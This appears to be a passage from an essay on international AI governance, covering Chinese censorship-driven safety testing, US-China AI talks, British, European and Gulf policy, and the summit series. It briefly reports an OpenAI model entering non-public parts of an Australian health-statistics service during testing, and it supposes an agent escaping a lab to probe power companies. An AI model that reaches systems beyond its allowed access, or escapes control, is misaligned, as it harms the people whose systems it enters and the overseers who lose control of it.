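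Larger firms sell testing as well as paperwork. RealAI offers to attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to monitor the model after release. It also publishes research on how people might lose control of AI. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, says it uses a service from the internet company NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. BotSmart, a competing testing provider, also tests whether a model's answers fit the official ideology.

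BotSmart claims that the Chinese AI safety market was worth more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, growing by 22.3% a year, but that growth rate would produce only about 199 billion. The 2024 figure also seems too high to cover only the filing requirement. If each of the 6,000 filings had cost 80,000 yuan in outside help, the total would be 480 million yuan, about half a per cent of BotSmart's 2024 estimate. The rest must come from other services, perhaps including ordinary cybersecurity.

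Much of what these companies sell is not safety work as most researchers outside China understand it. The regulator wants to be sure a chatbot won't call Taiwan an independent country or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a national standard that requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. It found that the standard protects users to some extent but puts the regime's political security first.

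China's censorship system could also help prevent other harms. Regulators can already stop a launch, and developers already employ people to test models, so officials could add questions about biological weapons much faster than another country could set up a licensing system from nothing. But until recently they had shown little interest in doing so. ChinaTalk notes that officials had hardly responded when leading Chinese models did poorly on tests of misuse and misalignment.

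### The Chinese rules of 2026

Chinese officials paid more attention to these dangers in 2026. In April, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees and review projects. China also banned AI companions for minors. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports both measures. It appeared in AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and tests frontier models.

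The national standards committee has a working group on AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, who also runs Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, on 31 March, he called for the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore how countries could recognise one another's test results. The group's vice-chairs include officials from the police ministry's research institute and the national cybersecurity emergency centre, so political and criminal threats will probably stay on its agenda. The committee's priorities for the year include the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China. In September, the committee published the third version of its safety framework, and the internet regulator warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

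These warnings are a change from late 2025, when a major state-affiliated think tank treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks, as AI Safety in China reported at the time. Ethics committees and frameworks don't necessarily correct such weaknesses, because a committee inside a company can approve every project it sees.

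Chinese companies haven't always kept promises to do more on safety. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept this promise, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. Shanghai AI Lab, which isn't a commercial developer, did publish its own plan, along with test results. In October 2026 AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had set up a safety department. The department's effect will depend mostly on how much authority and computing power it gets.

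AI agents may force the regulator to change its methods, since a list of banned words does little to stop an agent from transferring money to the wrong account. ChinaTalk expects the regulator to make companies liable for what their agents do and leave the technical problem to them. If managers faced prosecution, they would have a reason to pay for tests that find real faults. At present, they can often pay someone to fill in a form instead.

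### Racing to the frontier or spreading what exists

China's main published targets concern how widely people use AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets without building the world's most capable model, because a factory that uses last year's model to spot defective parts counts as much as one that uses the newest model.

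Chip shortages are another reason to concentrate on adoption. Chinese developers have reorganised their work around the shortage, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a collection of accounts from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese-made chips that they could otherwise spend improving the models. China also gives away much of its AI work. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models. Xi has offered poorer countries help with AI, and he proposed a shared open-source community at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

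But Beijing's conduct also suggests that it cares about frontier AI. Chinese developers still want more advanced chips, and state laboratories train new models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the advanced Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country that didn't want to compete would have less reason to accept worse chips now so that it could rely on its own later. Bessent has a reason to present China as years behind, since that makes American export controls look successful.

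The strongest sign of a change is that China has begun to guard its best models. In June 2026 Chinese officials started private talks about restricting foreign access to them. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. By late October, AI Safety in China was analysing new export controls on AI, though it didn't expect them to end open-weight releases. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on a speech Xi gave in July, includes a warning that Beijing's motive is unclear. It may worry about dangerous models, or it may just not want to lose its technology to foreigners.

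The evidence fits a government that puts adoption first and wants its companies to stay close behind the leaders. This is less threatening than an all-out race, but it still puts pressure on American developers, because a cheap Chinese model that is six months behind can take their customers. The difference between following and racing matters more to whether an American company should slow down. In the earlier example of an American company and a less careful rival, slowing down was worthwhile if the rival's chance of finishing first was below 60%. A country that mainly follows is more likely to stay below that threshold than one that is trying to lead.

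American decisions depend on beliefs about China that may be wrong. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers several views of the race's dangers. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners and that the results will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before anyone knows what a rival can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Karl Mueller points out that a state may attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible.

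Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and a race tends to reduce openness. A developer that expects its rival to copy a discovery will hide it, and China's new export controls are likely to have a similar effect. If each government could see how capable the other's models were without racing, they would get most of the benefit she describes at less risk. Talks between them might achieve this.

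### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks about AI in May 2024, and later that year they agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from groups that no government controls. That is a good place to start, because neither country gains if a terrorist group gets such a model.

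On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November".

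On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the November exchange or said who would staff the incident channel (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

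Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, among other subjects. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never launch a major operation by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Trump also told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

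The two leaders discussed AI in November, which could count as the promised exchange. But there appears to be no public report of the separate session Bessent had led people to expect, in which officials would compare testing methods. Officials may have met privately. If they did, neither government has said what they learned.

Trump's other statements that week make the agreement harder to interpret. He said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent sees no contradiction in competing over technology while agreeing on limits to its military use. He may be right, since enemies have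 signed arms agreements before, although those agreements usually had written terms.

The United States and China each suspect that the other will use safety to gain an advantage. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate on safety in good faith and that Washington should combine narrow talks with the toughest possible chip controls. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods as equals, and says China wouldn't accept a system of risk assessment that the United States had designed alone.

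Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants the countries to begin with narrow tasks, such as joint exercises and shared definitions, because one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and started probing American power companies, a quick message could help prevent retaliation. But it would help only if the laboratory noticed the escape and promptly told its government, and the Americans believed it was an accident.

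The United States and China may not have enough staff to make their dialogue work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can test models and decide what counts as a serious incident, the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process". McAleese counted only ten safety posts at CAISI, the American testing body, and the Chinese network began with no staff of its own. A few dozen capable officials on each side might now help the dialogue more than another summit would.

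Hostile use adds to the mistrust. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model in attacks on about 30 organisations. Such attacks give American developers a reason to screen their users more carefully. Bessent instead argues for more capability, saying that AI cyberattacks now come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

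### British research that anyone can use

Britain has done more than most governments to produce safety research for other countries to use. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after release. The institute's budget is about £66 million a year ($88 million at $1.33 to the pound), which is less than Anthropic spends on computing in two days.

The institute also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million, and contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others later raised the total to £27 million. The Canadian government's safety institute is also a partner. Such grants are especially useful for questions that developers neglect because the answers would help their rivals just as much. But OpenAI's money gives the institute a financial link to a company whose models it tests, so it matters that the institute can publish results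 the company dislikes.

The institute's staff also run the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a summary from a research centre at Fudan University, says the report's experts came from over 30 countries and international organisations. A prominent Chinese foreign policy think tank cited the report in May when arguing that managing AI had become a global problem. Shared research like this can give rival governments a common set of facts before they agree on any rules.

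Britain's testing of unreleased models depends on developers' cooperation, because no British law requires them to give the institute access. A developer that disliked the results could withdraw that access. Britain's influence therefore comes mostly from being useful to developers, for example by finding a fault that a company's own testers missed.

### European rules, enforced and postponed

The European Union can set rules for developers that want to sell there. Its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff, though McAleese counted only 50 of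 its posts as safety work.

At almost the same time, the EU postponed another part of the law. Companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and lending were due to meet stricter requirements in August 2026 and now have until December 2027. Makers of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready. Opponents thought the EU was giving in to pressure from industry and the United States.

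The delay matters less for frontier safety than it may appear, because it mostly affects companies that use AI or put it into products, and the duties to assess the most powerful models remain in force. But it does remove some of the pressure that customers might have put on developers. For example, a bank that doesn't yet have to check its lending system has less reason to demand proof of reliability from the developer.

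### Gulf money and a Swiss public model

Gulf governments push mainly towards capability, by making it easier for AI companies to build more. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, has invested in OpenAI and xAI and helped to start Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. OpenAI and its partners also planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. In February 2026 Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI, which is about 34 times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

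Anthropic had been wary of investment from the Gulf, but in a message published by Wired in July 2025, Dario Amodei told employees that the company would seek it, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He thought more than $100 billion was available in the region and that staying at the frontier without it would be much harder. This is the same reasoning as in the race models, because a company that refuses capital on principle has to compete with rivals that accept it.

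Gulf investors have some reasons to care about safety. A government that owns part of an AI company loses money if a disaster ruins the company, and one with a large data centre on its territory would not want a rogue agent running there. These investors could use their position to demand outside audits. But investors who want returns and computing power at home have stronger reasons to care about growth, and a company with $3 billion to spend can buy chips much sooner than it can train safety researchers.

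Governments can also build models themselves. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods are all public. It comes in versions with eight billion and 70 billion parameters. Researchers can look up where Apertus learned a dangerous fact or a prejudice, which they usually can't do with other open-weight models because most developers keep their training data secret.

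Switzerland's Apertus was never likely to compete with the leading American models, so it doesn't make OpenAI hurry. But research on a small model may also not apply to the far more capable systems that worry people most. Apertus is best understood as a research tool. A public laboratory that tried to reach the frontier would add another competitor, however cautious its staff were, and in models of AI races, more competitors usually mean more risk.

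Governments without a large market or a leading model can still investigate AI companies. Australia, for example, has an inquiry into OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that during an internal training and testing exercise in June 2026, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records. Australia is too small to affect OpenAI's revenue much, but if it published evidence about how the model got in, regulators and courts elsewhere could use that evidence.

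### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The declarations of four international summits show governments moving away from safety as their main subject. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of a smaller group listed safety alongside innovation and inclusivity as goals. Sixteen companies also made the most specific promises of the summit series there. They agreed to publish frameworks explaining what level of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do if they couldn't keep a model below it. These promises are more useful than general warnings because outsiders can check whether the frameworks exist.

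The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and its declaration focused on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. According to AI Safety in China, the summit produced no concrete safety protocols like those of the first two summits. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, along with economic growth, science and access to AI resources.

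The change doesn't prove that governments care less about safety than in 2023. Poorer countries had good reason to object to discussing the dangers of a technology they could barely obtain. As more countries joined, the hosts needed wording they could all accept. Some of the safety work also moved to smaller groups, such as the network of national testing institutes. But the summits gave companies a deadline for publishing their frameworks, and a meeting with a broader agenda is less likely to set the next one.

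### Whether each country waits for the others

Economists would expect governments to spend too little on safety research for the same reason that companies do. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million a year and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, spread across the world in proportion to income. The United States, with about a quarter of the world's income, would save $250 million, so it should pay for the programme even if nobody else did. Britain, with about 3%, would save only $30 million, so it should wait for the United States to run the programme and use the results.

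Britain spends $88 million a year on its institute, while the bill that would authorise $100 million for CAISI may never pass. Even if the bill passed, Britain would still be spending roughly seven times as much relative to its income, because its economy is about an eighth the size of America's. So the claim that every country waits for others fails here, where it should be easiest to confirm.

Britain probably gets benefits that it doesn't have to share. Its officials see powerful models early, which helps them protect British networks, and the country gains influence that its own AI industry wouldn't give it. The United States can also rely on safety work inside its own companies. But the economic argument may still be right that the world as a whole spends too little on safety. If Britain counted only harm to itself, it would value each pound of harm prevented worldwide at about three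 pence, and would stop spending long before the point that would be best for the world.

How much waiting matters also depends on the kind of work. A good method for detecting deception in models needs to be discovered only once. If five countries each have a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, and the others can then copy it. Protection against dangerous DNA orders depends on every country, because a terrorist can buy from the one with the weakest checks. If five countries each have a 90% chance of keeping effective checks, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. Generous spending by one government can therefore make up for the others' neglect of deception research, but not for their neglect of DNA checks.

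Language barriers and secrecy limit how much one country's work helps others. A Chinese developer can read a British paper, but it can't use a test that Britain keeps secret so that developers don't train their models on the questions. Countries are often least willing to share the most dangerous findings. For example, governments may hide what they learn about cyberattacks because the same knowledge helps their own spies.

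### Whether a large market can export its rules

The law professor Anu Bradford popularised the term "Brussels effect" for companies adopting European rules worldwide when separate versions of a product would be too expensive. Whether AI developers do this depends on what the rule requires. If the EU required a $20 million test for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, the test would cost the same however many countries the model was sold in, and the developer would know about any fault before selling the model elsewhere.

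A rule about how a model answers users is easier to confine to the EU. Suppose a company with $60 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, and a required filter costs 1% of revenue wherever the company uses it. Using the filter everywhere would cost $600 million a year. Using it only in the EU would cost $120 million, plus perhaps $30 million to maintain two versions. The company would therefore use the filter only in the EU, unless customers elsewhere wanted it too.

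The company could also leave the European market. At an operating margin of 11%, like the one Anthropic reported, its EU sales would earn about $1.3 billion a year in operating profit, so it should accept duties that cost less than that. A young company with small European sales would have much less to lose. Companies also sometimes withhold products to avoid legal uncertainty. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images.

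Developers' responses to Europe's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how they can comply with the AI Act, give the claim some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so even a developer that disliked much of the code was willing to accept the part about severe risks. But California was preparing similar requirements at the time, and several developers already had safety frameworks, so these commitments can't be attributed to Europe alone.

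Chinese rules also affect users in other countries, though less obviously, because a developer that trains a model to avoid forbidden subjects at home may publish the same weights worldwide. Those weights carry some of the restrictions, along with any weaknesses. If Chinese regulators check carefully for political criticism but not for help with cyberattacks, a user in Brazil may download a model that avoids the first but provides the second. Users can easily remove unwanted political restrictions by retraining an open-weight model, but they can remove useful safeguards just as easily.

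Another way to spread standards is for a few powerful countries and companies to agree on them first. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (in Kreps and colleagues) propose an "AI cartel" that would make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example by requiring distinct hardware. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments bought only from members. The proposal might make an arms agreement easier to check, but it would also give the leading companies a say over who may compete with them, which is what opponents of a "safety cartel" fear.

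### How to find out

Researchers could test the effect of Chinese rivalry by comparing how American developers react to Chinese and American releases. If developers shorten safety testing after a strong Chinese model appears, but not after an equally strong American one, rivalry with China is adding pressure beyond ordinary competition. If they react the same way to both, a treaty with China would remove only part of the pressure. The comparison requires records of how long each developer tested each model, which companies rarely publish in full.

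China could clarify some of its intentions by publishing how Shanghai AI Lab and similar institutions divide their computing power between safety and capability. A simpler sign would be the internet regulator rejecting a popular model's filing because the model could help someone make a pathogen, rather than because of its political content. That would be strong evidence that Chinese safety policy had changed.

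Economists could test whether countries wait for each other by checking how other governments' spending changes when Britain raises its institute's budget. Their spending should fall or stop growing if they are free riding, and rise if Britain's example encourages them. The test would probably need several years of figures, because there are so few institutes and their budgets change for many other reasons.

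How far European rules reach is the easiest of these questions to study. An independent tester could buy access to the same model in Paris, New York and São Paulo, ask it the same dangerous questions and compare the answers. A safeguard that disappeared outside the EU would show where Europe's influence stops, though identical safeguards in all three cities wouldn't prove that Europe was responsible for them.
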